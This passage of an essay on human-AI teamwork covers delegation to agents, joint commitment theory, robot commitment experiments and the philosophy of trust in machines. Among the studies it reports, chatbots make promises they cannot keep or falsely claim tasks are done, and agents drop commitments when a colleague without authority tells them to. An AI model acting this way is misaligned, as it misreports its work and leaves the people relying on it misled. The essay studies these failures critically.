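People who worked with an agent sent 56 per cent more messages but made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text, and they left 17 per cent more of the writing to their partner. They gave more instructions and put less effort into building rapport. Teams that left more of the writing to the agent tended to produce better text, but their advertisements were more alike.

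Fewer edits don't necessarily mean that people over-relied on the agent, because leaving its text alone was sensible if the text was good. To judge whether they relied on it appropriately, we would need to know whether they edited the bad passages more often than the good ones. Ju and Aral also measured delegation only for text, so we can't tell from their figures whether people relied on the agent less for images, where it was weaker.

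### How much freedom users give an agent

In these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI could do. At work, users often decide this themselves and may change their minds as they gain experience.

Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams that had worked with a sociable agent in their chats and documents. The agent could act without a request, for example by reporting a software fault or scheduling a meeting because of something in a chat. Participants saw this independence as "a progressively earned privilege", and how much they accepted depended partly on whether they thought it would reduce their own control.

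People were cautious partly because the agent often missed a team's unwritten rules. Scheduling a meeting is technically easy, but it is harder to recognize when two colleagues would rather settle the matter quietly. Teams could restrict which files the agent opened and whom it messaged privately, and mark any message or document as off limits.

The interviews show what users want, but not how often they approve an agent's actions without reading them. The interviews also come from one technology company, whose employees may be unusually willing to experiment.

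Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, give the example of a programmer whose reliance on a coding assistant changes with its performance. She first accepts its suggestions to save time, checks more carefully after some turn out to be wrong, and relaxes when the assistant does well again. Chen and colleagues argue that developers should design AI for this whole process instead of training it to produce answers that users like in the moment.

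The programmer is responding to evidence, but she may have too little of it. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one action out of 100, and a user approves each of its first 50 actions. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of them contains a harmful mistake. If she then lets the agent act without approval, she can expect about five harmful mistakes in the next 500 actions. A colleague who sees a mistake on the first day may still require approval for every action by the same agent months later.

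The two users give the agent different amounts of freedom because of luck. An organisation can reduce this problem by pooling its users' records, provided the users report mistakes and read what they approve.

A user might also give an agent more freedom because she expects it to ask when something is unclear. In *Position*, a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of whether an agent would ask. They gave ten tasks to a research agent based on GPT-5-mini, which could ask its user questions and was encouraged to do so. It asked one question across the ten tasks. When something it needed was missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on.

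When Emami and colleagues instructed the agent to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The only reply it received was an automatic message to continue, so the drop doesn't show that asking people is harmful. The test also suggests that users shouldn't take an agent's silence to mean it has everything it needs. For decisions that matter, such as deleting a file or cancelling an appointment, a fixed requirement to ask is safer than leaving the agent to decide.

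### Measuring the sense of being a team

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires developed to measure whether people experience a machine as a good partner. In both, people rate how far they agree with a series of statements, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

The *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* concerns the partner's behaviour in a single task. Its 14 statements cover, for example, whether the partner made its aims clear, responded to guidance and seemed dependable. These statements and the ideas of common ground and directability draw on the same research on joint activity. The *Teaming Perception Scale* concerns the sense of being a team, which may develop over repeated tasks. Three of its nine statements are about the team as a whole, three about the partner's contribution and three about the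 respondent's own.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 people. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players work together to lay cards in the right order. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and relies on a limited number of hints. Every student played two rounds with another person, two with a program whose rules came from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the first program.

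| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Another person | Rule-based program | Self-taught program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner's cooperativeness | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

In Schmidt and Loidolt's terms, playing with the rule-based program is collaboration and playing with the self-taught one is cooperation. Programs that learn with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with other partners, so the students may have disliked the self-taught program's play rather than its unpredictability. The result therefore doesn't establish that people feel less like a team when nobody has laid out what the machine will do.

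Students rated their own contribution about equally high whichever partner they played with. When they played with the self-taught program, those who thought it less competent tended to rate themselves more highly. The rules of Hanabi may partly explain this, because they leave players little choice about whether to cooperate. Attig and colleagues also suspect that people like to think of themselves as good partners. A clerk's belief that she is doing her share is therefore weak evidence that she is still checking the machine's letters.

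In the second study, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some more helpful than others. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a route planner only on its cooperativeness. Attig and colleagues thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

### Why feeling like a team is not evidence of reliability

Ratings in the card game fell sharply for a program that the researchers expected to be a poor partner, so a low score can be a useful warning. A high score is much less informative because the questionnaires record impressions. Attig and colleagues note that researchers still have to compare these impressions with objective results such as error rates.

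Even an attentive user often can't perceive the differences that matter. Suppose a clerk works with two systems that draft discharge letters. One makes a mistake in 3 per cent of letters, the other in 0.2 per cent. With the costs assumed earlier, she should check every letter from the first system and none from the second. But after 20 letters from the first, there is a 54 per cent chance that she has seen no mistake. If that system is also the friendlier one, she may feel more like a team with it than with the more reliable system.

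Companies that call an agent a "teammate" may encourage this feeling. To measure the word's effect, researchers could give two groups the same system with the same errors, describe it to one group as a tool and to the other as a teammate, and compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. If the teammate group followed more of both, the label would have increased reliance without improving calibration.

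Neither Attig and colleagues nor Ju and Aral ran this test, but both offer clues about labels. The students learned, after playing but before filling in the questionnaire, whether their partner had been a person or a program. Knowing this may have contributed to the small gap between the person and the rule-based program, but it can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs, which had the same label. How a partner played seems to have mattered more in this game than its label.

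In Ju and Aral's experiment, participants who recognised that their partner was an AI wrote more about the task and less about personal matters. However, the experiment didn't randomly assign who would recognise the AI, and people who spot an AI may also be better at using one. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied also had a friendly manner, so its users' reactions don't isolate the effect of the word "teammate". An employer could test that effect by describing a new agent differently to two groups, inserting a few known errors into its work, and comparing how many each group catches.

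## Joint commitment: whether a machine can be bound to a shared task

When two nurses agree to turn a heavy patient together, they make a joint commitment, a bond that entitles each to expect the other to keep going until the patient is lying safely. If one of them hurts her wrist, she has to say so before she lets go. If she walks off, the other can demand an explanation.

People can share a goal without being committed to pursuing it together. Two strangers may both want a snowed-in road cleared and start shovelling from opposite ends. If one goes home early, the other may be disappointed, but the first has broken no agreement. When two parties are jointly committed, each can count on the other to keep working, to give notice before withdrawing, and to answer for letting her down. Someone who works with a machine needs to know which of these she can count on it to do, because that affects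 how closely she has to watch it and whom she can turn to if it fails.

### Four accounts of acting together

Philosophers disagree about what turns separate actions into a joint one. Schmidt and Loidolt compare four main accounts. The examples in the table illustrate each account's central idea.

| Account | What makes an action joint | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content (Michael Bratman) | Each person intends that they do it together, their plans fit, and they know this about each other | Two people paint a house and agree on one colour |
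| Mode (John Searle, Raimo Tuomela) | Each person intends it as "we" and not as "I" | Dancers run for shelter as part of a ballet, while strangers caught in the rain make the same movements separately |
| Joint commitment (Margaret Gilbert) | The parties bind themselves as one "plural subject", and none can cancel alone | Two people go for a walk together, and one may object if the other strides off |
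| Social ties (Hans Bernhard Schmid) | People's feelings and desires connect them to each other | Friends cook a meal, each wanting the others to enjoy it |

Robotics research nearly always follows the first account, usually without discussing the others. Schmidt and Loidolt think this is because that account is the easiest to program. A robot's software can represent the goal, the robot's part and the person's part, and update all three as the work proceeds. They argue that the other accounts require parties that have experiences.

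It is not clear that today's machines meet the conditions of even the first account, Bratman's. Strasser and Wilby point out in *The AI-Stance* that Bratman requires both parties to intend the end as well as contribute to it, so someone who helps to make a hollandaise sauce at gunpoint isn't truly collaborating. A machine may be expert at choosing means, but a designer or user sets its end, and the machine cannot reconsider it. Strasser and Wilby still see more than tool use, and propose a minimal, lopsided kind of joint action in which the human supplies the ends. Schmidt and Loidolt also accept human-machine joint action only in a limited sense.

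They may be too quick to dismiss the second account. They doubt that a "we" intention can be described in terms of information without turning it back into an intention with a particular content. But game theorists have described a form of reasoning that starts from "we". Suppose a nurse and a robot can meet at either of two doors. Meeting at the near door saves two minutes, meeting at the far door saves one, and going to different doors saves nothing. A program that selects its own best choice given the nurse's should go to the far door if it predicts that she will, and she may be reasoning about the robot in the same way. A program that selects the pair of choices that is best for them as a group picks the near door for both and then does its part. The difference lies in the reasoning, and a programmer can write it down. This does not give the program a sense of "we", but it shows that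 a machine could have part of what the second account describes.

Gilbert's account is the most relevant to whether a machine can be bound to a task, because the bond is its essential element. A machine can store a record of an agreement, but it is harder to determine whether it can also owe the other party anything.

### The joint persistent goal

Computer scientists have defined a form of joint commitment precisely enough for a program to follow. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) introduced it with two drivers, one of whom leads the other towards home until the second recognises the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this.

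These intentions aren't enough to hold the convoy together. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has no reason to continue, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also fail when both drivers are considerate. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way. The follower may foresee this mistake and be afraid to stop.

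Levesque and colleagues therefore defined a *joint persistent goal*, which Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, used to explain what people gain from working as a team. Let *p* be the state that two parties want to bring about, and *q* their reason for wanting it. They have a joint persistent goal when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that each wants *p* to become true.
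3. Until they mutually believe that *p* has come true, that it never will, or that *q* no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has *p* at least as a *weak goal*.

A mutual belief is one that both hold, that both believe the other holds, and so on without end. A party has *p* as a weak goal if it is in one of these states:

- It does not believe that *p* is true yet, and wants it to become true.
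- It believes that *p* is true, and wants to make this mutually believed.
- It believes that *p* will never be true, and wants to make this mutually believed.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* applies the theory to teams of software agents. It adds that an agent that privately finds the goal irrelevant because *q* is false must make this known to the whole team.

The weak goal solves a problem in a simpler definition, which required both parties to keep wanting *p* until they mutually believed it was impossible. A party that privately discovers that *p* is impossible can't go on pursuing it, so under the simpler definition there could never have been a joint commitment. With the weak goal, that party stops pursuing *p* and takes on the new task of informing the other, a duty that lasts even after the joint goal has ended.

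The definition also requires each party to keep working when it only suspects that the other has stopped. Levesque and colleagues consider this rational because a party that wastes some effort can count on the other to tell it eventually, and because the joint project would collapse if everyone left at the first doubt. They also point out that suspicion can prevent a joint commitment from forming, as with treaties between hostile states, because each side must believe that the other shares the goal and that the other believes the same of it.

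### A robot that finds its task impossible

Suppose a nurse gives a transport robot a blood sample that must reach the laboratory within an hour. After five minutes the robot finds that the only lift it can use is out of order.

If the robot's program does not require it to inform anyone, the robot marks the task as failed and returns to its charger. The nurse assumes that the sample has arrived. By the time the laboratory calls an hour later to ask where it is, the sample is useless and the patient needs another needle.

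When the program has the duty, it replaces the goal of delivering the sample with the goal of making the failure known. It messages the nurse and waits for her to confirm. If she doesn't, it repeats the message and then alerts the ward's desk. She collects the sample and takes the stairs because the lift is still broken, with more than half an hour to spare. The robot has still failed to deliver the sample, but the patient doesn't need a second needle.

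The duty also changes what the nurse can infer from silence. Suppose the robot gets stuck on 5 per cent of its runs, and 80 per cent of successful deliveries arrive within 15 minutes. If the laboratory has received nothing after 15 minutes and the robot never reports failures, the chance that the robot is stuck is about 21 per cent. If the robot promptly reports 98 per cent of its failures and the nurse has still heard nothing, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, so she can get on with her work.

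A hospital should therefore measure how often the robot reports its failures as well as how often it fails. Testers can deliberately block lifts and doors and count the missing messages. If they stage 150 independent failures and the robot reports them all, the rule of three would support a claim that it leaves at most 2 per cent of such failures unreported. But the robot can report only the failures it detects. If the sample falls on the floor and the sensors register that someone has taken it, the robot will report that the delivery is complete.

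The nurse has the same duty. If a doctor cancels the blood test while the robot is on its way, the delivery is now pointless, and the nurse should cancel the robot's task.

Strictly speaking, one message and one confirmation do not produce mutual belief. The robot's program registers that the nurse has read the message, but she can't be sure her confirmation arrived. If the robot acknowledges it, the program can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) argues that joint behaviour does not require this endless series. The parties need not act at the same moment, so it can be enough for each to have the relevant beliefs when doing their part. Firefighters act jointly even though some arrive late and others leave early. Similarly, a nurse who starts her shift halfway through the delivery needs to know about the broken lift only when she decides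 what to do about the sample.

Some messages are also unnecessary. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), which treats communication in teams as a choice with benefits and drawbacks, shows that a team needs no message about reaching its goal if every member can observe the full situation. For example, a surgeon already holding the clamp does not need the robot to announce the handover.

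### The Basic Compact

People rarely spell out duties like these. They rely on the Basic Compact, the tacit agreement to keep working together and to signal before dropping out. It also commits them to correct misunderstandings they notice, and sometimes to put aside a short-term goal of their own for the joint one.

People need to keep renewing a compact after they first agree to it. In conversation, they do this by taking turns, looking interested and asking when they haven't understood. If someone stops, the others begin to wonder whether she is still taking part. The compact breaks down when someone leaves without making this clear. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026), which models commitments among several agents, includes an example in which one of three people breaks a joint commitment to go to a party by not answering in a group chat, while the other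 two remain jointly committed to going.

Drivers on a highway also have a compact, although each is making her own journey. They follow the rules of the road because they all want to arrive safely. A driver rushing someone to hospital may have good reason to break those rules, and she can switch on her hazard lights to warn the others that they can no longer predict her as usual.

A driver uses the lights to give notice without asking permission, so a party can withdraw from a compact openly and for good reason. Levesque and colleagues, by contrast, see no teamwork in ordinary traffic. The two views are compatible if people with separate goals can coordinate under a compact, whereas a joint persistent goal requires a shared goal. On either view, a driverless car that can no longer interpret the road should warn the drivers around it before it does something unusual.

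The researchers who proposed the compact wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter into it as fully as people do. They thought some machines might one day take part in a limited way, as a young child or a novice does. Today's agents use language much better than the machines of 2004, but an agent's promise to report back is useful only if the agent keeps it.

### Promises in place of a shared bond

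Promise Theory, which Mark Burgess proposed in 2004 for networks of self-managing computers, has no shared bond. Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself" (Burgess, 2026, *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*). A promise is an intention that one agent has made known to others. It places no obligation on those other agents, who are free to ignore it.

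For anything to pass between two agents, one must promise to give it and the other must promise to accept it, and only what is both offered and accepted passes. If a robot offers to text a nurse about failures but she keeps her phone in a locker, the offer has no effect.

In this theory, delivering the blood sample takes at least four promises. The robot offers to carry the sample, and the nurse accepts. The robot offers to report a failure, and she promises to read the report. The duty to give notice follows automatically from a joint persistent goal, but here it has to be a separate promise. This makes the theory useful as a checklist, because a designer who writes down every promise will notice if nobody has promised to read the robot's messages.

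Burgess calculates that when a delivery passes through several intermediaries and everyone wants full assurance, the effort required grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Three parties form 3 pairs that may need to exchange promises, and five parties form 10. In practice, people trust some of the links without checking them.

Burgess also adopts a *Downstream Principle*, under which the receiver of a promise has the final say over the outcome and bears the risk that the other agent will break it. A user whose provider fails "only has its own policy to blame", because it could have arranged an alternative. This is sensible advice for a hospital, which can keep a porter on call in case the robot breaks down. It is much less convincing when applied to the patient who needs a second needle, since she chose neither the robot nor the backup. Burgess does separate this responsibility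 from moral blame, which he leaves to norms and law.

Burgess warns that an agent waiting for a person to reply might classify her as unreliable after a while and go elsewhere for its next step. A designer can reduce this risk by separating permission to stop waiting from permission to act. If a doctor hasn't approved a medication change within ten minutes, an agent could move on to another patient's paperwork, but it shouldn't change the medication.

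### Promises that AI agents make

Chatbots readily make promises, including some they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from systems that will not run again until the user writes. The team gave language models 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder or call back, and varied which tools the models had.

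Four smaller open-weight models, given no tools and no information about their situation, failed in 45.9 per cent of their replies, for example by promising something impossible or claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading model, failed in 4.4 per cent, although it also judged the replies. Telling the smaller models that they could not act between messages nearly halved their failures. However, when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. Tang and colleagues wrote more than half of the requests themselves because they found few requests for later action in the public chatbot records they searched, so the percentages don't show how often users meet this problem.

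A user can't tell from the wording whether the system has any means of keeping such a promise, but a developer can find out much more easily by checking whether the system can run at the promised time and has made an entry in a calendar or task list.

Keeping a promise also requires knowing who may cancel it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put six models into a simulated company chat. A team member asked the assistant for something, such as booking a room once an agenda was final, and the assistant promised to do it. Later, someone cancelled the request, but only the person who had made it, or someone authorised to decide, could release the assistant from its promise.

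The models made opposite mistakes. After the person who had asked for the promise cancelled it, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, still carried it out in 69 per cent of runs. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, hardly ever did this, but when a colleague told them to drop the promise, they did so in 89 and 83 per cent of runs, mostly without asking the person who was counting on it. Even when nobody cancelled, the six models failed to carry out 8 to 64 per cent of their promises, partly because one kind of request left out necessary information.

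Wei and colleagues found that two simple measures helped. They added a paragraph to the instructions about who may cancel a request, and had the agent keep a written list of its commitments. One model, GPT-6 Luna, handled 49 per cent of cases correctly with the paragraph alone and 83 per cent with both. The list recorded what the agent still had to do, and the paragraph gave the rule for changing it. A committed person keeps both in mind, but an agent can follow them without feeling committed to anyone.

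### Whether people feel committed to robots

Psychologists have also studied whether a person comes to feel committed to a machine. *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment* (Székely, Powell and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The participant steered the snake left and right, and a partner steered it up and down, to collect apples. The apples appeared more and more slowly, so each round became boring. The participant decided when to end the round and received no reward for playing on.

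The researchers told participants that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and showed them videos of it practising. Before each round, the robot supposedly had to decipher a distorted string of characters to unlock the game. The string had 3 characters in easy rounds and 12 in hard ones. In fact, a simple program steered the snake, and the deciphering was an animation.

The 26 people in the analysis played for an average of 83.5 seconds after the robot had apparently worked hard and 74 seconds after it had not, a difference of about 13 per cent. The standardised effect was medium, at 0.54. The difference did not shrink noticeably during the session, although people played shorter rounds as time went on.

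Participants also had to wait longer before the hard rounds, 16 to 20 seconds compared with 4 to 8, so they may have played on because they had invested more of their own time. An earlier study by Székely and Michael, *Investing in Commitment*, offers some evidence against this. It used the same game and found that people persisted longer when a supposed human partner had made an effort, but found no significant effect in a control experiment with the same waits, in which the partner was described as an algorithm. Waiting therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the robot and the algorithm were partners in separate experiments, and a significant result in only one of them doesn't establish that the partners had different effects. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a "robot" or an "algorithm" and compare the two groups.

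Later work has looked at other kinds of effort. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues had iCub and a person take turns teaching each other new skills. When repeating a demonstration, the robot either slowed down, as a patient teacher would, or sped up. The researchers expected people to put more effort into teaching the slower robot in return, and they report that its adaptation increased people's commitment. In *True grit?*, Székely, McEllin and colleagues link the effect of a partner's perceived effort to cognitive control, which helps people stay focused on a demanding task.

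Powell and Michael suggest in *Feeling committed to a robot* that a sense of commitment could make people more patient when a robot is working badly, and more watchful when it works so well that the task becomes boring. For example, it might help a clerk stay alert while checking hundreds of nearly faultless letters.

Patience with a bad machine may be a mistake, though. Persisting in the Snake game took only a few seconds, but a nurse who gives a failing robot one more chance may delay a patient's treatment. The partner's apparent effort was also unrelated to how well it played, so it was no reason to rely on the partner more. A designer who adds signals of effort should test whether people stay watchful with a good robot and still give up on a bad one. If they persist equally with both, the signals have made it harder for them to match their reliance to the robot's performance.

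These experiments also show commitment only from the participants. They felt committed to a robot that wasn't taking part, so their feeling can't be evidence that the machine is bound to anything.

### Function, feeling and obligation

Schmidt and Loidolt deny in section 3.2.4 of their article that people can have joint commitments with machines, but in section 4.2 they require such commitments for collaboration. The two passages are consistent if the first concerns felt commitment and the second concerns only functional commitment. Felt commitment includes what they call an "inner affirmation" and requires experiences. A machine is functionally committed if it stores an agreed task, keeps working on it, and gives notice before it stops.

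The text partly supports this reading. In section 4.2, Schmidt and Loidolt cite research that applies commitment to robots, and say that models made of information can support the processes involved. Their conclusion also allows that machines might make commitments differently from people. But they use the same term in both sections without marking a change of meaning, so the distinction is a repair to their account that they don't state themselves.

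Even the functional requirement seems too strong for collaboration. A robot that hands over instruments and shuts down without warning when its battery is empty can still meet Schmidt and Loidolt's definition, though it is a poor collaborator. Functional commitment is better understood as something designers should build in. It probably matters even more in cooperation, where an agent may work unobserved for hours using methods nobody foresaw.

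The distinction also leaves out obligation, which is central to Gilbert's account. A nurse who promises to cover a colleague's shift and then forgets doesn't feel committed or act on her promise, but she still owes the colleague the shift. Feeling committed also isn't enough to create an obligation. A visitor may feel committed to helping on the ward even though nobody has asked her to or is counting on her.

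Schmidt and Loidolt could reply that only beings with experiences can take on obligations, even if they don't feel them at every moment. Companies are a difficult case for this view because their contracts bind them even though they have no experiences. This is partly because a company has money to pay for a breach and conscious people who act and answer for it. A transport robot has no money, and nobody could sensibly reproach it. It can therefore have the function of commitment without the feeling or the obligation, and any obligation towards the nurse must belong to someone else.

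### Who answers when the machine defaults

Suppose the robot finds the lift broken, the nurse hears nothing, and the patient needs a second needle. Promise Theory helps identify whom to ask, because each party can only have promised its own behaviour.

| Party | What it can promise | How it might have failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | To supply a program that reports failed deliveries | The program closed the task without sending a message |
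| Hospital's technical staff | To maintain the network the robot uses | The corridor by the lift had no signal |
| Ward | To have someone read and confirm the robot's messages | The message arrived on a phone that nobody was carrying |

A record of when the program detected the fault, sent the message and received a confirmation would show which of these happened, and without it each party could blame the others.

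The user may share responsibility, but how much depends partly on what others led her to believe. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal about liability for harm caused by AI agents, uses Bratman's conditions for joint action to identify the risk that she will be misled. On its account, working with an AI agent is not joint action in his full sense, but the agent creates a "functional illusion" of it. The user believes that she and the agent share a plan, while the agent may depart from what she wants. If a company advertises an agent as a partner that will see a task through, a user who stops checking on it has a better excuse than Burgess's Downstream Principle allows.

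Strasser and Wilby also suggest that a person who couldn't predict what a machine would do, or couldn't react in time, may deserve a smaller share of the responsibility. This would reduce the nurse's share if the robot failed silently, but not if she had ignored three messages. They propose giving the machine some responsibility within a limited domain, and leave open whether liability insurance could help it meet that responsibility.

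Insurance could compensate the patient, but she may also want to know why nobody noticed that her sample had gone missing, and the ward staff need to know that it won't happen again. The robot can supply the record, but someone at the manufacturer or the hospital has to explain to her what happened and correct the fault.

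## Social partnership: whether a machine can be trusted as a person is

A transport robot has no obligation to the nurse who sent it, even if it reports every failure. Schmidt and Loidolt go further and argue that she cannot properly trust it as she would a colleague.

### The argument

Put in order, their argument has five steps:

1. Social partners do not treat each other only as means. A social partner must therefore be someone whom others can treat as an end in itself.
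2. Whether others can treat something in this way depends on what it is, and not on how they regard it.
3. Partners share intentions in the full sense. This requires each of them to have experiences and to perceive that the other has them too.
4. Trust in the full sense is directed at another's good will and intentions, which only a being with experiences can have.
5. Present machines have no experiences. People can therefore rely on them, but cannot have them as social partners or properly trust them.

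Schmidt and Loidolt accept that people can feel real trust in machines, but they think this trust can be misplaced. Similarly, someone who mistakes a rope for a snake is really afraid, even though the rope gives her no reason to be.

### Children, sheepdogs and ends in themselves

The idea of an end in itself comes from Kant, who thought persons are autonomous because they can choose the principles they act on, even against their inclinations. If partners had to be autonomous in this sense, only morally mature people would qualify. Schmidt and Loidolt reject that standard because we also partner with children and working farm animals.

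Drawing on Aristotle, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that an animal's life has an end of its own. Food, rest and freedom from pain are good for a sheepdog whatever the farmer wants from it. By contrast, a transport robot needs a charged battery only because the hospital wants its linen delivered.

This standard seems too broad, however, since an oak also grows and repairs itself without serving anyone's purpose, yet nobody has an oak as a partner. Something else must separate the dog from the tree. Schmidt and Loidolt say in their conclusion that a candidate for being an end in itself would need some form of phenomenal consciousness, though they allow that someone may one day find another basis. The condition of being an end in itself therefore can't be used as independent evidence that partners must be conscious. It does explain why consciousness matters, since things can go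 well or badly for the dog from its own point of view.

Near the end of their paper, Schmidt and Loidolt write that strong partnership can develop only between conscious and "in fact, human-like" agents. Taken strictly, this excludes working animals such as the sheepdog, which they used as examples against Kant's standard. It seems better to include the animals and drop the requirement of human likeness. A machine then fails to qualify because it has no experiences, and giving it a face and a pleasant voice doesn't bring it closer to qualifying.

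Being an end in itself is also not enough for partnership, since two tennis players can respect each other as persons while each tries to beat the other.

### Whether appearance is enough

Schmidt and Loidolt's main opponent on the second step is the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In *Humans, Animals, and Robots* (2010), he argues that we should study relations with robots by looking at how the robot appears to people. Sometimes a person experiences a machine as a "quasi-other", something more than a thing, as when she swears at her computer. He calls this an alterity relation and thinks it can develop whether or not the machine is conscious.

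Schmidt and Loidolt object that "sociality needs two". They quote Coeckelbergh as saying that what an entity really is becomes irrelevant to how the human-robot relation develops, but they omit the end of his sentence, which limits the claim to the relation "as an alterity relation". He also says that such a relation need not be a reciprocal one between two selves. Much of his position is therefore compatible with theirs. A patient may experience a care robot as somebody, and this may explain why she talks to it, but the experience does not make the robot her partner.

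They do disagree about how to judge such relations, because Coeckelbergh thinks appearance also matters. He supports his approach with a comparison to animals. We keep dogs as companions and treat most pigs as raw material for meat, though pigs share a lot with us biologically. He attributes the difference to how each animal appears to us in a particular setting.

This is a good explanation of how people treat pigs, but it doesn't show that the treatment is right. A pig can suffer as much in a shed as in someone's living room, so a farmer who sees only a unit of production has overlooked something about the pig. Similarly, a patient who sees a friend in a care robot may be wrong about the robot. Coeckelbergh himself notes that a relation with a robot can weaken when someone learns that it "cannot really do this", so people evidently care about what the robot is as well as how it appears.

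According to *Sven Nyholm, Humans and Robots; Ethics, Agency and Anthropomorphism*, a review of Nyholm's book, he recommends some moral restraint towards robots that look or behave like people or animals. He bases this on respect for human beings and others with moral status, not on anything owed to the robot. A nurse could accept this advice without thinking of the robot as a partner.

### Empathy and shared intentions

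For the third step, Schmidt and Loidolt draw on the philosopher Thomas Szanto's account of shared intention, which he developed from the work of Edmund Husserl. The account has four levels, each dependent on the one before. Suppose two nurses are caring for a restless patient. Each perceives the other as a conscious person. This gives them a sense that they are both experiencing the same ward, which lets them communicate about it, for example by nodding towards the patient. Only then can they form a group that intends to calm him together.

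The account depends on a view of empathy in which people see each other's emotions directly rather than infer them. When one nurse sees the other's flushed face and tense shoulders, she sees her colleague's anger, because the flush and the tension are part of it. Schmidt and Loidolt contrast this with a robot that measures the air temperature, tracks someone's facial movements and calculates that the person is probably warm and thirsty. The robot may be right, but it doesn't understand what thirst feels like.

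It is disputed whether people perceive emotions so directly. According to other theories, we infer what others feel or simulate it in our own minds. If so, the robot's method is closer to ours than Schmidt and Loidolt suggest, although the robot would still lack the experience of thirst.

People can also act together without seeing each other. A nurse and a pharmacist who have never met can sort out a patient's medication by text message, and a nurse who is bad at reading faces can be an excellent colleague. The account can allow for these cases if it requires only that partners be able to perceive others as conscious, not that they do so every time they act together.

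Other philosophers define social interaction differently. *Carving Up Participation* reports that Hanne De Jaegher and colleagues allow for social interaction with robots if the robots are autonomous in the right sense. But autonomy in that sense is usually tied to the processes by which living things maintain themselves, so it is unclear how a machine could have it.

Szanto's account is therefore the least secure part of the argument. Schmidt and Loidolt could drop it and still say that a machine without experiences is neither an end in itself nor a source of good will.

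### Between a tool and a partner

Strasser and Wilby, who propose a minimal kind of joint action between people and machines, reject two common reasons for treating every machine as a mere tool. The first is the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that acting intentionally requires a network of connected beliefs. On this view, someone who means to pour coffee must also believe, for instance, that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to take part in joint actions without such a network. The second is John Searle's view that mental states are biological, like digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that a living body may be just one way of realising agency.

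One proposal is that people who act with a machine should take an "AI-stance" towards it. They would treat the machine as rational in choosing the means to a goal, within the area it was designed for, but would not expect it to evaluate the goal. A receptionist who takes this stance might let an agent decide how to fit 40 patients into a timetable, but would decide for herself whether one patient's scan matters more than another's check-up.

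Schmidt and Loidolt can accept most of this, since they already regard collaboration and cooperation as weak partnerships. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call such interactions social. The middle ground also gives no reason to trust a machine in the full sense, because a machine can choose means well without caring about anyone.

Strasser and Wilby's description of machines as "completely silent" about ends is out of date, because chatbots can now argue at length about which of two goals matters more. Strasser and Wilby also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, would become a colleague if it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons. Today's chatbots come much closer to this than Watson did, and Dennett's test doesn't mention consciousness.

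Schmidt and Loidolt could answer that giving a reason to care is different from caring. A chatbot can write a persuasive case for seeing a frightened patient first even if nothing matters to it. This answer seems right about trust in the full sense, but someone who wants a colleague only to point out flaws in a plan may need no more than Dennett's test requires.

### Trust that a contract will hold

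The fourth step depends on Baier's view that trust involves another's good will. Some philosophers, including Katherine Hawley, instead connect trust with commitment. On their view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has committed to it and to count on her to keep that commitment. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adapts this idea to machines. Under its definition, a person trusts an AI model with respect to a contract if she believes the model can keep the contract and accepts that she will be vulnerable if it doesn't.

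A "contract" here is any behaviour people expect of the model, and Jacovi and colleagues insist on stating it explicitly. A clerk might trust a system to copy dates correctly into discharge letters, but not to describe a poor prognosis tactfully.

They call trust *warranted* if the model's ability to keep the contract is what causes it, and propose a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
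2. Change how good the model really is, for example by making it worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

If the clerks' trust falls when the letters get worse, it was at least partly warranted. If it stays the same, something else caused it, such as an attractive screen. Trust can be unwarranted even when the model works well, because the clerks may be right to rely on it only by luck.

Jacovi and colleagues rejected the word "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI models and can feel betrayed by them, but not by a stool. Yet they also say that AI has no real intentions. Suppose two clerks use the same system, check the same letters and expect the same error rate, but only the first thinks the system has intentions. By this definition, the first clerk trusts the system and the second only relies on it. The difference comes from a belief that Jacovi and colleagues consider false,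 which is the mismatch that Schmidt and Loidolt warn about.

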